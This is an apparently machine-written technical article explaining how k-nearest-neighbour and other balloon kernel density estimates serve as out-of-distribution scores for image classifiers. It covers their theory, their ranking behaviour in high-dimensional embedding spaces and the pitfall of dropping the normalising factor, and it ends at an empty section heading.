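# Balloon kernel density estimates as out-of-distribution scores for classifiers, and their failures in high-dimensional embedding spaces

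## How does a deployed classifier decide that an input is unlike its training data?

A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to assign each input to one class from a fixed list. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while the classifier is in use, inputs that do not come from the distribution that supplied those examples. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and inputs that do come from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). Many detection methods estimate the density of training examples around a new input and flag the input if that density is low. One such estimate is the balloon density estimate, a kernel density estimate (roughly, a count of nearby training examples) whose width depends on the point being tested. In the best-known case, the width is the distance from that point to its k-th nearest training example.

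Classifiers are usually built on the assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They need a separate detector because inputs in practice can be anything. A network trained only on cats and dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other, because those are its only outputs.

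### Softmax confidence

A neural network that classifies images works in two stages. Most of its layers turn the image into a vector of numbers, the embedding, which detection methods usually read at the layer just before the output. The final layer then computes one number per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a constant. A function called the softmax converts the logits l_1, …, l_C into probabilities:

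p_c = exp(l_c) / (exp(l_1) + … + exp(l_C))

The softmax probabilities are positive and sum to 1, and none of them represents "something else". The largest is the softmax confidence, which depends only on the differences between logits. If the cat–dog network computes logits of 6 for cat and 1 for dog, its confidence in cat is 99.3%. Logits of −4 and −9 give the same confidence, although the support for both classes is far weaker.

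Softmax confidence does not fall with distance from the training data. Logits are linear in the embedding, so confidence usually rises as an embedding moves outward, away from the boundary between two classes. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a softmax layer can learn to give intermediate probabilities where classes overlap, but does not on its own become less confident far from the data.

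Low confidence is hard to interpret because the input may be familiar but ambiguous, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, or it may be foreign to the task. The first case is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data and remains however much data one collects. The second is an example of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data and shrinks as more arrives. In *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) attribute the confusion between the two largely to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1.

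Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with deliberately ambiguous digits added, and then tested them on pictures of clothing. The entropy of the softmax output, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability across the classes, separated clear digits from ambiguous ones well. On clothing, however, it took almost any value, and the same picture could get low entropy from one network and high entropy from another trained on the same data.

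### The scoring pipeline

The alternative is to leave the class probabilities aside and compare the new embedding with stored ones. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, give a version whose numbers will serve as the running example. The classifier is a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck. The steps are these:

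1. Before deployment, run all 50,000 training images through the network and store their embeddings, each a vector of 512 numbers. This is the reference set. Sun and colleagues also rescale every embedding to length 1.
2. When a new image arrives, compute its embedding in the same way.
3. Compute an OOD score from the new embedding and the reference set. Here the score is the distance to the 50th nearest stored embedding (k = 50), so a higher score means a less familiar image.
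4. Compare the score with a threshold. Below it, accept the image and output the predicted class. Above it, flag the image, for instance by passing it to a person.

The threshold comes from ID data alone. It is typically the value that accepts 95% of ID images, so the detector wrongly flags about one ID image in twenty. Some papers, including the one by Sun and colleagues, negate the distance so that high scores mean familiar inputs, which doesn't change the decisions.

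Only step 3 involves density. Softmax confidence with its sign reversed can replace the density score there, and the thresholding and decision work the same way. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and it remains the standard baseline.

### Near-OOD, far-OOD and two measures of success

What counts as out-of-distribution depends on the application. Benchmarks for classifiers mostly use images of classes that the network was not trained on as their out-of-distribution inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution for a network trained to recognize dogs, even though blur changes the distribution of pixels.

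They also divide OOD inputs by difficulty. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes. For CIFAR-10, they come from CIFAR-100, which has different classes but the same original source, and from Tiny ImageNet, another set of small object photographs. Far-OOD inputs hardly resemble the training classes, and the benchmark takes them from handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, and Zhang and colleagues found no clean way to divide its OOD datasets by meaning, so they sorted them by how difficult they were for existing detectors. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still follows this convention. Near-OOD results on ImageNet are therefore low partly because the datasets were put in that group for being hard to detect.

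AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is one of two numbers that summarise a detector. It is the probability that a random ID input has a lower OOD score than a random OOD input. Suppose three ID images have OOD scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two OOD images have 0.5 and 0.9. The ID image has the lower score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

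FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95%) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. If that threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 ID images and 60 of 200 OOD images, FPR95 is 30%. Zhang and colleagues count OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two versions of FPR95 are not directly comparable, but AUROC is the same under either convention.

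The softmax baseline does better on these measures than you would expect from its logic. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91%. That makes no sense as a probability, but real digits usually received higher confidence, giving an AUROC of 90%. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs for the baseline of 88.03% on near-OOD inputs and 90.73% on far-OOD inputs.

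A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at a threshold one might use in practice. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the baseline averaged an AUROC of 90.86% and an FPR95 of 57.67% over five OOD datasets. It therefore accepted more than half of the OOD images at the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images.

These numbers also reflect the confusion between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes. These photographs are plainly ID, but the networks' confidence is low because more than one label fits. Scores based on the logits reached an AUROC of only about 60% in separating them from OOD images from a related dataset. The networks also made the opposite error on pictures of striped textures, where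 they were about as confident as on ID images and detection was close to chance.

### Density as a score

A probability density p(x) is the probability per unit volume near a point x. If p is the density of ID embeddings, a low p(x) is a natural sign that an input is OOD. An ambiguous digit need not have low density, since the training set contains others like it. In the digit experiment of Mukhoti and colleagues, embedding density separated clothing from both clear and ambiguous digits in a network they had constrained to keep different inputs apart, but it failed to do so in two older designs without the constraint.

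The odds that x is OOD depend on p_out(x)/p(x), where p_out is the density of the OOD inputs, but a density score uses only the denominator. Li and colleagues make this objection and illustrate it with one-dimensional data, where the ID and OOD distributions are normal with variance 1 and have means of 0 and 2. The ratio is then exp(2x − 2). A density score flags a point at −3 because its ID density is very low, although the point is nearly 3,000 times likelier under the ID distribution than under the OOD one. A point at 1.5 has a much higher ID density, but is 2.7 times likelier to be OOD than ID if the two sources are equally common. Ranking by low density is right when p_out is roughly flat over the region in question, which is a reasonable default assumption because nobody knows p_out in advance.

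One still has to estimate p from a finite sample. Mukhoti and colleagues fitted one Gaussian (a multivariate normal distribution) to each class, which takes little computation and worked well in their tests. Sun and colleagues object that embeddings need not be Gaussian, and a formal test on their embeddings rejected normality for every class. With thousands of embeddings per class, such a test can reject normality even when the departure is slight, so this result alone does not show how much the Gaussian assumption worsens out-of-distribution detection.

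A kernel density estimate does without the assumption. For reference points X_1, …, X_n in d dimensions, Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, writes it as

p̂(x) = (1 / (n h^d)) · Σ K((x − X_i) / h)

where the sum runs over all n points. The kernel K is a bump centred on zero, often the Gaussian exp(−‖u‖²/2) divided by a constant that makes it integrate to 1. The bandwidth h is the width of the bump, and it sets how far away a training point still counts. Each training point contributes a bump, and the estimate is high where many bumps overlap. In the running example n is 50,000 and d is 512.

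With one fixed h, the factor in front of the sum is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking. *A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance* (2023) describes the resulting score, the average kernel value between the test input and the training data, with low values indicating OOD. The choice of h matters a great deal, though Chen says the shape of K matters little in practice.

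The difficulty is that no single h suits data of uneven density. Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, uses the lengths of 86 spells of psychiatric treatment, which run from 1 to 737 days and crowd together at the short end. Take the simplest kernel, a flat one that counts the spells within h days of the test value. For two choices of h the counts are:

| Test value (days) | Spells within 20 days | Spells within 100 days |
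|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 | 63 |
| 200 | 0 | 23 |
| 500 | 0 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| −50 | 0 | 33 |

With h = 20, the window is too narrow for the sparse part of the data, so spells of 500 and 5,000 days both get a density of zero, even though four of the recorded spells are longer than 500 days and none comes near 5,000. With h = 100, the 500-day spell correctly gets the higher density, but an impossible spell of −50 days now gets a higher density than one of 200 days, because its window includes many of the short spells. Silverman found the same conflict with smooth kernels. A width of 20 left the long tail noisy, while a width of 60 made the main bulge too broad and still left a slight bump in the tail.

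A Gaussian kernel reduces the first failure but does not eliminate it. Embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart. With h = 0.04, a training point at distance 0.6 contributes a term proportional to exp(−112.5), about 10⁻⁴⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Working with logarithms avoids the rounding, but in sparse regions the nearest one or two of the 50,000 training points then supply almost the whole sum. A larger h would let more points contribute, but it would also blur the edges of any class whose embeddings are close together.

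The obvious remedy is to make the width large where data are sparse and small where they are dense. In the treatment data, a window must extend only 1 day from a test value of 30 to include three spells, but 109 days from a test value of 500. *Variable Kernel Density Estimation* (Terrell and Scott, 1992) distinguishes sample-point estimators, which give each training point its own width, from balloon estimators, which set the width according to the point being tested.

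## What is a balloon density estimate, and how is the k-nearest-neighbour estimate a case of it?

In a balloon estimator, the constant h of the ordinary kernel estimate becomes a function h(x) of the test point:

p̂(x) = (1 / (n h(x)^d)) · Σ K((x − X_i) / h(x))

For any single test point this is an ordinary kernel estimate, because all n reference points share the same width h(x). That width changes between test points, so the factor 1/h(x)^d in front of the sum also changes and no longer cancels when densities at different test points are compared. *Bandwidth selection for kernel estimation in mixed multi-dimensional spaces* (Bugeau and Pérez, 2007) uses a more general form with a matrix in place of h(x), which lets the kernel be wider in some directions than in others, but the k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) estimate needs only the scalar h(x).

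### From a uniform kernel to the k-NN estimate

The uniform kernel equals 1/V_d inside the ball of radius 1 and zero outside it, where V_d is the volume of that ball, so the kernel integrates to 1. In one dimension the ball is the interval from −1 to 1 and V_1 = 2. In two dimensions V_2 = π, and in general V_d = π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ(m + 1) = m! for whole numbers m.

Now set h(x) = r_k(x), the distance from x to its k-th nearest reference point. Exactly k reference points lie within that distance, counting the one on the edge, and each adds 1/V_d to the sum. The sum is k/V_d, so

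p̂(x) = k / (n V_d r_k(x)^d)

The k-NN estimate is the fraction of the sample inside the ball, k/n, divided by the ball's volume, V_d r_k(x)^d. *Lectures on the Nearest Neighbor Method* (Biau and Devroye, 2015) describes the k-NN and fixed-bandwidth estimates as dual. The fixed-bandwidth estimate counts the points within a chosen radius, while the k-NN estimate uses the radius needed to reach a chosen number of points.

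With k = 3, the estimate from the 86 treatment spells is 0.017 per day at 30 days, 0.00016 at 500 days and 0.000004 at 5,000 days. The fixed window of 20 days gave zero at both 500 and 5,000 days.

In the running example, k/n is 0.001 for every input and V_512 is π^256/256!, or roughly 10⁻³⁸⁰, which is too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Anyone who needs the density therefore has to compute its logarithm. Sun and colleagues don't need the density, since only r_k(x) differs between inputs.

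### Where the estimate came from, and why it converges

The idea came from work on classification. Fix and Hodges used it in a 1951 report for the US Air Force on assigning observations to groups without assuming a form for each group's distribution. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry were working on the same problem when they turned the idea into a general density estimate for any number of dimensions in *A Nonparametric Estimate of a Multivariate Density Function* (1965). They also proved the estimate consistent, meaning that it converges to the true density as the sample grows.

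In a preliminary report, Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry set out the argument. Consider the ball around x that just reaches the k-th neighbour, and call the true probability inside it U. Nobody knows U, but its distribution is the same for every continuous distribution of the data and in any number of dimensions: a Beta distribution with mean k/(n + 1). When k is small relative to n, its standard deviation is about 1/√k of its mean, or 14% for k = 50. If the ball is also small enough for the density to be nearly constant inside it, U is close to p(x) times the ball's volume. Dividing k/(n + 1) by that volume then gives approximately p(x). (Later authors write n for n + 1, which makes no practical difference with 50,000 points.)

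The proof therefore requires that k grow without limit, which removes the noise, and that k/n go to zero, which shrinks the ball. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry assumed that the density is positive and continuous at x. Biau and Devroye proved convergence at almost every point for any density, under the same two conditions on k.

Silverman later pointed out that the k-nearest-neighbour estimate is the kernel estimate with a uniform kernel and width r_k(x), and that any other kernel can replace the uniform one. In 1992, Terrell and Scott compared balloon and sample-point estimators, treating nearest-neighbour methods as one of several ways to vary the width.

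### Widths attached to the training points

Breiman, Meisel and Purcell had introduced the sample-point estimator in 1977. With h_i for the width at training point X_i, the formula is

p̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ (1 / h_i^d) · K((x − X_i) / h_i)

In their version, h_i is proportional to the distance from X_i to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other training points. The more isolated a training point is, the lower and broader its bump. The widths don't depend on x, so one can compute them all before seeing any test input.

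The sample-point estimate is a probability density because it is the average of n bumps that each integrate to 1. *A Note on the L1 Consistency of Variable Kernel Estimates* (Devroye, 1985) gave conditions under which its total absolute error, ∫|p̂ − p|, goes to zero for every true density. When Silverman applied the estimate to the treatment spells, the noise in the long tail disappeared, and the main part of the curve showed structure that was barely visible even in an undersmoothed fixed-width estimate.

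Abramson (1982), in *On Bandwidth Variation in Kernel Estimates*, instead proposed widths proportional to p(X_i)^(−1/2). A training point where the density is a quarter as high gets twice the width. In theory this cuts the bias, the estimate's average error over repeated samples, from order h² to order h⁴. Terrell and Scott showed that in many practical situations, including normal data, the commonly applied version achieves only order (h/log h)², a small improvement on h². They attribute this to nonlocality, which Bugeau and Pérez explain as the influence that very distant observations can have on the sample-point estimate at x. Bugeau and Pérez also report that in Terrell and Scott's simulations the sample-point estimate did very well on small to moderate samples, but its performance relative to a fixed bandwidth declined as the sample grew.

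### A smooth balloon with constant total weight

The k-NN estimate has a hard edge: the k-th neighbour counts fully and the next one does not count at all. Mills (2016), in *Efficient statistical classification of satellite measurements*, describes a balloon estimator without this edge:

1. Give each training point a Gaussian weight w_i = exp(−d_i² / (2σ²)), where d_i is its distance from x and σ is the width.
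2. Add up the weights to get W. The density estimate is W / (n (2π)^(d/2) σ^d).
3. Choose σ so that W equals a constant W_c, the same for every test point.

The third step follows from requiring the width σ to be proportional to the spacing of training points near x. If the density there is p, there is on average one training point per volume 1/(np), so neighbouring points are about (np)^(−1/d) apart. If we set σ = c(np)^(−1/d) for some constant c and substitute the estimate from step 2 for p, σ cancels, leaving W = c^d (2π)^(d/2), which is the same for every x.

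As σ increases, W rises steadily from the number of training points exactly at x, usually zero, towards n, so there is one solution for any W_c in that range. Mills finds it by starting with a σ that is certainly too large. Squaring a weight has the same effect as dividing σ by √2, so the algorithm squares all the weights repeatedly until their sum is no more than W_c, then interpolates between the last two widths. This avoids recomputing the exponentials at every step, which would be the slowest part.

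W_c corresponds to k. If the Gaussian is replaced with a weight of 1 up to distance σ and 0 beyond it, W becomes the number of training points within σ. Requiring that number to be k gives the k-NN estimate again.

### Five points on a line

These estimators behave differently away from the data. For example, suppose the reference points are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and k = 2. At x = 2.5, the two nearest points are both 0.5 away, so the k-NN estimate is 2/(5 × 2 × 0.5) = 0.4. At x = 10, the second nearest point is 3, which is 7 away, so the estimate is 2/(5 × 2 × 7), or about 0.029. At x = 20, that distance is 17 and the estimate is about 0.012.

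The table also includes three Gaussian estimates for comparison. W_c = 2 in Mills's rule, and each sample-point width is half the distance from the reference point to its second nearest neighbour.

| x | k-NN, k = 2 | Mills, W_c = 2 | Sample-point | Fixed width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.203 |
| 2.5 | 0.400 | 0.199 | 0.225 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻³² |
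| 20 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁷ | about 10⁻²²³ |

Within the range of the data, the k-NN estimate is the roughest of the four. It zigzags between 0.2 and 0.4, with a sharp corner at every turn, although the points are evenly spaced. Mills's estimate stays close to 0.2. Using k = 2 exaggerates the k-NN estimate's roughness, but Silverman's k-NN curve for 107 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, with k = 20, still has visible corners.

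At 10 and 20, which lie outside the data, the fixed-width estimate is practically zero. The sample-point estimate is larger because the reference point at 4 has a wider bump than the points in the middle, but that bump's Gaussian tail still falls off quickly. Both balloon estimates stay at ordinary magnitudes because their width grows with distance from the data.

For x > 4, the second nearest reference point is always 3, so the k-NN estimate is 0.2/(x − 3), which roughly halves when a large x doubles. In d dimensions the estimate falls as 1/‖x‖^d, because r_k(x) is close to ‖x‖ when x is far from all the data. Mills's estimate falls at the same rate.

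### Why the estimate is not a likelihood

A tail that falls as 1/x has infinite area, so the k-NN estimate is not a probability density. In the example, the area under the estimate between 0 and 4 is already 1.11. The right-hand tail from 4 to x adds 0.2 · ln(x − 3), which passes 1 near x = 151 and grows without limit. The integral is also infinite in d dimensions, because at distance R the estimate falls as 1/R^d while the volume of a thin shell grows as R^(d−1), so every doubling of R adds about the same amount. Biau and Devroye prove that the integral is infinite for every sample and every k.

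The k-NN estimate therefore cannot serve as a true likelihood. Integrating it over a region does not give the probability that an input lands there, and no constant can rescale it to fix this, because its total integral is infinite. One also cannot choose between two values of k by comparing the likelihood of held-out data, because that comparison is valid only if both functions integrate to the same finite total, so that a higher value in one place requires a lower value elsewhere.

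Where training points are plentiful, the k-NN estimate is a reasonable value for p(x) in the odds p_out(x)/p(x). Far from the data, it falls as 1/‖x‖^d however fast the true density falls, so odds computed from it mean very little. For example, if the ID density is a standard normal in one dimension, moving from x = 10 to x = 20 divides the true density by about 10⁶⁵ but the k-NN estimate by only about 2.

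Sun and colleagues rescale embeddings to length 1, which puts them all on a sphere of finite area and removes the infinite tail. The estimate still isn't guaranteed to integrate to 1 there, but a detector that only compares scores with a threshold set on ID data doesn't need it to.

### Bias, variance and the best width

The best width at a point balances two kinds of error: bias, which grows as the kernel widens, and variance, the estimate's scatter from one sample to the next, which grows as the kernel narrows. Zambom and Dias (2012), in *A Review of Kernel Density Estimation with Applications to Econometrics*, derive both errors for one dimension. For small h, the version in d dimensions is

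bias ≈ ½ h² μ₂ ∇²p(x)

variance ≈ R p(x) / (n h^d)

where ∇²p(x) is the sum of the second derivatives of p along each axis, μ₂ is the variance of the kernel along one axis, and R is the integral of K². The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Setting its derivative with respect to h to zero gives the best width:

h*(x) = [ d R p(x) / (n μ₂² (∇²p(x))²) ]^(1/(d+4))

The best width is larger where the density is flatter, and it shrinks slowly as the number of points, n, grows. In one dimension it is proportional to n^(-1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many points. At the centre of a standard normal distribution, with 1,000 points and a Gaussian kernel, the best width is 0.23. The true density there is 0.399, and the estimate is on average about 0.011 too low, with a standard deviation of 0.022.

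The formula gives an infinite width where ∇²p(x) = 0. It also requires the density and its second derivatives, which are unknown, but in practice one can start from a preliminary estimate. The balloon function in the R package ks, documented in R Documentation's *Variable kernel density estimate*, starts from a default bandwidth and derives the others from a formula that minimises mean squared error. It works on two-dimensional data.

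In a large sample, the k-NN width r_k(x) is about (k / (n V_d p(x)))^(1/d), which depends on the density but not on its curvature. Substituting this width into the variance formula with a uniform kernel gives a variance of p(x)²/k, so the standard deviation is 1/√k times the density, or about 14% of it for k = 50. This agrees with Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry's calculation. The k-NN estimate therefore has about the same relative noise everywhere, but its bias is not controlled and can be large in the tail, where the ball is large. The substitution is a shortcut, because the formulas assume a width chosen in advance, while r_k(x) depends on the sample. Mack and Rosenblatt (1979), in *Multivariate k-nearest neighbor density estimates*, derived the bias and variance for k-NN widths directly and compared them with those of ordinary kernel estimates, particularly in the tail.

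The two rules can disagree badly. In a standard normal distribution, the density at distance 3 from the centre is 90 times lower than at the centre. The formulas above give the following ratios between the width at that distance and the width at the centre:

| Dimensions | Best width | k-NN width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 90 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

In one dimension, the k-NN width grows far too much in the tail. By three dimensions, it is off by a factor of about 3, because r_k(x) depends on the d-th root of the density.

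This probably explains much of Terrell and Scott's main finding about balloon estimators, which is that all versions of the nearest-neighbour estimator perform poorly in one and two dimensions and begin to be useful in three or more. In one dimension, no rule for varying the width with the test point improved the estimate much. Bugeau and Pérez went further, calling the balloon estimator very efficient above three dimensions, and so built an image-segmentation method for five-dimensional data around it. The finding is about accuracy as a density estimate, and it is no assurance of good performance in 512 dimensions.

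### Can the data choose the width?

The k-NN estimate requires choosing only one number, k, while a fully flexible balloon estimator requires choosing a whole function h(x). In *Variable Kernel Estimates*, Devroye and Lugosi prove that no method can choose this function from data near-optimally for all densities. They measure error as the expected value of ∫|p̂ − p|, the L1 error, and compare the error of a rule that computes h(x) from the sample with the lowest error that any h(x) could achieve if the density were known.

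For a single bandwidth used everywhere, the same comparison comes out well. Devroye and Lugosi had shown earlier that, for suitable kernels, a data-based choice can keep the error in large samples within a factor of three of the best possible. With a variable width, no constant factor is enough. Their theorem covers densities on an interval of the real line that are nondecreasing and convex, and whose maximum height times the length of the interval is at most 7/3. For n ≥ 24 and any data-based rule, the largest ratio of the two errors over this class is at least

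n^(1/10) / (324 √κ)

where κ is the length of the interval on which the kernel is positive, multiplied by the integral of K². It is 1 for the uniform kernel and larger for others. The kernel must be symmetric and nonnegative and must vanish outside a bounded interval, which excludes the Gaussian.

The proof compares the errors achievable with and without knowing the density. Where a density is convex, a narrow kernel gives an estimate that is on average too high or exactly right, and a very wide kernel gives one that is too low, since the estimate goes to zero as the width grows. Some width in between therefore gives an unbiased estimate, and this width need not shrink as n grows. Someone who knew the density could use it to reach an error of order n^(−1/2). Without that knowledge, no estimator can guarantee an error below order n^(−2/5) over the whole class. Dividing the second rate by the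 first gives n^(1/10).

These densities are simple, so assuming the true density is monotone or convex does not avoid the problem. In a second theorem, Devroye and Lugosi show that the difficult density need not change with the sample size. For any sequence of data-based rules, there is one bounded, nondecreasing, piecewise convex density for which the ratio exceeds a_n · n^(1/10) at infinitely many sample sizes n, where a_n is any sequence that decreases to zero, however slowly.

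The bound is weak in practice. With 50,000 points and a uniform kernel it is about 0.009, which is too small to rule anything out, and it does not reach 1 until n is around 10²⁵. Devroye and Lugosi did not try to find the best constants, so the real loss may be larger at ordinary sample sizes, but the theorem doesn't show that it is. They also prove the theorem only for one dimension. They expect a similar result in higher dimensions, but had not yet worked out the rate that the proof requires there.

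The theorem doesn't imply that a fixed bandwidth is better. It compares estimates with the best variable width, which can be much more accurate than any fixed one, and Devroye and Lugosi accept that some variable-width estimates outperform fixed ones. They also describe a workable compromise in which h(x) is constant on each of m intervals. Both the intervals and the widths can then be chosen from the data, with an error within a constant factor of the best, plus a term of order √(m log n / n). The difficulty appears when the number of separate widths approaches the number of data points. L1 error is also a stricter criterion than OOD detection requires, since a detector only has to rank inputs correctly.

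## What does the adaptive width contribute to the ranking of inputs?

An OOD detector uses a density estimate only to put inputs in order, so the adaptive width matters only insofar as it changes that order. For the k-NN estimate, the density and the distance give exactly the same order. The logarithm of the estimate is

log p̂(x) = log(k / (n V_d)) − d log r_k(x)

With k and the reference set fixed, the first term is the same for every input, and the second falls as r_k(x) grows. Ranking inputs from highest to lowest density therefore puts them in order from shortest to longest distance. AUROC depends only on how many ID–OOD pairs are in the right order, so it is identical for the two scores. FPR95 is identical too, because every threshold on the density corresponds to a threshold on the distance.

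In the running example, the 50th neighbour is 0.50 away from the first input and 0.51 away from the second. This difference makes the estimated density at the second input about 25,000 times lower, but both scores give the same ranking, with the second input below the first.

The exponent d doesn't affect the order either. Sun and colleagues use 511 instead of 512 in their derivation, because embeddings of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the space around it. Someone who thought the embeddings varied in only 20 directions would use 20 and get enormously different densities, but the same ranking. Nobody has to know the right exponent to rank inputs, but this also means the ranking cannot reflect any change in the exponent from place to place. Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space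 Geometry?*, let the intrinsic dimension vary across the data and show that r_k(x) then depends on both the density and the local dimension.

Sun and colleagues also prove that thresholding r_k(x) gives the same decisions as thresholding the estimated probability that the input is ID. They assume that OOD inputs have a constant density wherever the estimated ID density is below some level, and zero density elsewhere. The result largely restates the rank equivalence. It holds even where the density estimate is poor, because it concerns the estimated probability.

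Some papers use "k-NN score" to mean the average distance to all k neighbours. One is *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark of OOD detectors for predicting the properties of materials. This average also depends on the distances to the nearer neighbours, so it can rank inputs differently from r_k(x). On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well when each used its best k.

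### Mills's rule

Mills adjusts the width σ for each input to keep the sum of the Gaussian weights at W_c. The density estimate is then W_c / (n (2π)^(d/2) σ^d), in which only σ varies between inputs. The width alone therefore again determines the ranking, and a wider kernel means a less familiar input. Mills (2018), in *Accelerating Kernel Classifiers Through Borders Mapping*, states the rule for any kernel that depends only on distance divided by width, so the same is true of all such kernels.

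Ranking inputs by σ can give a different order from ranking them by r_k(x), because σ depends on the distances to all the reference points and r_k(x) depends on only one distance. With the five reference points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the earlier example, the k-NN estimate is twice as high at 2.5 as at 2, while Mills's estimate is very slightly higher at 2.

### A Gaussian kernel with width r_k(x)

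A third option is to set h(x) = r_k(x) and use a Gaussian kernel in place of the uniform one. The kernel sum now varies between inputs as well as the width:

log p̂(x) = constant − d log h(x) + log S(x)

S(x) = Σ exp(−‖x − X_i‖² / (2h(x)²))

The sum S(x) cannot vary much between inputs. The k nearest training points lie within h(x) of x, so each contributes at least e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, and S(x) is at least k e^(−1/2). No term exceeds 1, so S(x) is at most n. The logarithms of the sums at two inputs therefore differ by at most log(n/k) + 1/2.

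Suppose the first input has the larger width, h₁, and the second has h₂. The width term favours the second input by d log(h₁/h₂). Once that exceeds log(n/k) + 1/2, no arrangement of the training points can reverse the order. In the running example the limit is log(1,000) + 1/2, or about 7.4. The ratio of distances needed to settle the order depends strongly on the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | Ratio h₁/h₂ that settles the order |
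|---|---|
| 1 | 1,650 |
| 2 | 41 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.08 |
| 512 | 1.015 |

In two dimensions, one input's k-th-neighbor distance has to be about 40 times the other's before the kernel sum can no longer affect which ranks higher, but in 512 dimensions it only has to be 1.5% larger. For the 2,048-dimensional ImageNet embeddings of Sun and colleagues, with roughly a million training images and k = 1,000, a difference of about 0.4% is enough.

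However, the kernel sum can still change the order when r_k(x) differs between inputs by only a percent or so, as it may when distances concentrate. For example, two inputs might both have their 50th neighbour at distance 0.50, while one has thousands of training points just beyond that distance and the other has none there. The k-NN estimate gives both inputs the same density, but the Gaussian estimate gives the first a higher one.

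Only ID–OOD pairs whose distances are within 1.5% of each other can change order, so the two AUROCs differ by at most the share of such pairs. If 4% of pairs are that close, the difference is at most 4 percentage points in either direction.

### Compared with a fixed width

A fixed width can also reduce the ranking to a single distance, r_1(x), from the input to its nearest training point. With the Gaussian kernel and h = 0.04 from the earlier example, the kernel sum is at least exp(−r_1(x)²/(2h²)) and at most n times that, so for a given r_1(x) its logarithm can vary by at most log n, or 10.8. An input whose nearest training point is 0.63 away must therefore rank as less familiar than one whose nearest point is 0.60 away, wherever the other 49,999 points are.

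In sparse regions, a narrow fixed kernel ranks inputs mainly by the distance to their nearest neighbour, while the balloon estimate with k = 50 ranks them mainly by the distance to their 50th. This is an improvement because one stray or mislabelled training image can no longer make an out-of-distribution input look in-distribution. But a detector can get the same benefit by using the 50th-neighbour distance without a kernel.

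### Leaving out the normaliser

Programmers can safely leave out the factor h^(−d) both when the width is fixed and in a kernel classifier. Mills estimates the probability of a class by dividing the total kernel weight of its training points by the total for all training points, so the factor cancels. It is therefore easy to take working code, replace h with h(x), and use the kernel sum as an OOD score without restoring the factor.

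This discards most of the signal. With the uniform kernel and h(x) = r_k(x), the sum is proportional to k for every input, and under Mills's rule it is W_c for every input. Both scores are therefore constant, so each has an AUROC of 50%.

With a Gaussian kernel the result can be worse than chance. For the five reference points, with k = 2 and h(x) = r_2(x), the values are:

| x | Width h(x) | Kernel sum S(x) | Density estimate |
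|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.48 | 0.198 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.24 | 0.197 |
| 10 | 7 | 2.62 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 17 | 2.86 | 0.013 |

The density estimate is nearly equal at the two points inside the data and much lower outside, as it should be. The kernel sum alone, however, is highest at 20, the point farthest from the data. From far away, all the training points are at nearly the same distance, so each is about one kernel width away and contributes about 0.61. In the running example, the sum for a very distant input would approach 0.61 × 50,000, or about 30,000, almost the largest value it can take. For an ID image in a compact class, most training points are many widths away and contribute almost nothing.

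This happens because S(x) depends only on ratios of distances. If every distance from x doubles, h(x) also doubles and the sum stays the same. Wilkinghoff and Tan derive a similar cancellation for the k-th neighbour distance divided by the average distance to the nearest K neighbours. If the density is smooth around the input, the density drops out of the leading term of that ratio. They want this effect because uneven density among normal examples is a nuisance in their application, but a density score has to vary with the density.

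### Numerical underflow

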